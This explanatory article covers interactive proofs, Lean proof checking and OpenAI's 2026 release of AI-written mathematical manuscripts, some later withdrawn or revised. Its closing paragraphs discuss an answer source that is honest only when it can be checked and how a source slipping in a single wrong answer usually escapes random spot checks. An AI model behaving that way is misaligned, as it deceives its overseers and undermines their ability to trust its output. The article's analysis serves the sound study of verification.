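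A simple illustration uses two balls that look identical to a colour-blind man. His friend claims that one is red and the other green. He holds the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls really were identical, she would be right only half the time, and her chance of getting 20 answers right in a row would be about one in a million. He can therefore become almost certain of a difference that he can't see and doesn't have to trust her about. (He still can't tell that the difference is one of colour, since she might be looking at a scratch.)

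An interactive proof is the general version. The verifier runs in polynomial time and can make random choices, while the prover has unlimited computing power. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but any prover has only a small probability of convincing it of a false one. The verifier can make that probability as small as necessary by repeating the test.

One method turns a claim about many cases into a claim about a formula, then tests the formula at random points. For example, in the statement "x or y", each of x and y can be 0 (false) or 1 (true). The expression x + y − xy is 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false, so its sum over the four cases is the number of true cases, which is 3. A dishonest prover might claim that the sum is 4.

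The verifier asks for a formula in x alone, after adding up the cases y = 0 and y = 1. The correct formula is

x + (x + 1 − x) = x + 1

and its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 3. To get a total of 4, the prover has to send a different formula, such as 2x + 1. The verifier then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 10, and asks the prover to justify the value at x = 10. The prover's formula gives 21 there, but the correct value is 11. The verifier accepts only straight-line formulas, and all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 101. Two different straight lines then agree at no more than one of the 101 points, so the prover has at most one chance in 101 of escaping at this step.

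The prover must now send a formula in y, for x = 10, whose values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 21. The values of the correct formula, 10 − 9y, add up to only 11, so the prover must lie again. The verifier picks a second random number for y and this time calculates x + y − xy directly. The verifier accepts the false formula only if it gives the correct value at that point, so the prover's total chance of success over both rounds is at most 2/101.

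With 100 variables there would be 2^100 cases, but the verifier would need only 100 rounds and one direct calculation at the end. A prime larger than 101 keeps the risk of error tiny. But the prover may need an enormous amount of computation to find the correct formulas.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, extended this method to every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists call this class of problems PSPACE, and the result is known as IP = PSPACE. The class includes deciding which player can force a win from a given position in Hex, on a board of any size. The equality also means that interactive proofs with a single prover don't work for any problem outside PSPACE.

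The guarantee holds even if the prover is far more intelligent than the verifier and wants to deceive it, provided the prover cannot predict the verifier's random numbers. If it had known that the verifier would choose 10, it could have sent a false formula with the correct value at 10. The claim must also be a precise mathematical statement, so an interactive proof can establish who wins at Hex but not whether it will rain tomorrow.

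### Mathematics that a computer can check

Mathematicians can also have a computer check a written proof. In Lean, a programming language for this purpose, a fairly small core program checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. This check requires no mathematical insight or knowledge of who wrote the proof.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which the model received about 4,000 problems, and that each result took an average of about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro's standards. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that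 some of the others could contain errors and promised to fix problems quickly.

According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew the three because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about those without a Lean proof.

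A Lean check shows that a conclusion follows from the stated definitions and assumptions, but a person still has to check that these are the intended ones. Suppose someone tries to prove the famous unsolved conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines "prime" as "odd". Lean would accept a one-line proof, since any even number is 1 plus an odd number. The statement is usually much easier to check than the proof because it is much shorter, but checking it requires someone who understands the subject.

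OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, shows how a machine-checked proof can differ from the written proof it is meant to verify. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to OpenAI's figures in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then found that the formal proof, written in the language Lean, did not correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean proof probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says the model may have found two different proofs. If so, the check supports the result but not the written proof that mathematicians were trying to follow.

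A check is useful only to people who can carry it out. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence part of another famous problem, about the Yang–Mills theory in physics. But OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, so outsiders could not test the claim.

### The next answer

Even a perfect check covers only the answer being checked. Someone who has verified that 83 × 97 = 8051 has learned little about whether the same source will be right or honest next time. Published successes are a particularly poor guide to this. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also release the problems its model failed to solve, because without them outsiders can't tell what kinds of problem it fails on.

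Random sampling gives better evidence. If 1,000 answers chosen at random from a large batch all turn out to be correct, a checker can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of the batch are wrong. But that confidence does not extend to answers to a different kind of question, such as whether a new drug will be safe over thirty years, which may be impossible to check until it is too late to matter. The checker cannot use any available observation to tell a source that is always honest from one that is honest only when someone can check.

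When answers can be checked but the checks take a lot of work, the checker can wait until the source has committed to all its answers and then choose at random which ones to check. If each answer has a one in ten chance of being checked, a source that has slipped in 50 wrong answers has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of escaping detection. But a source that has slipped in just one, which may be enough to do the damage, has a 90 per cent chance.
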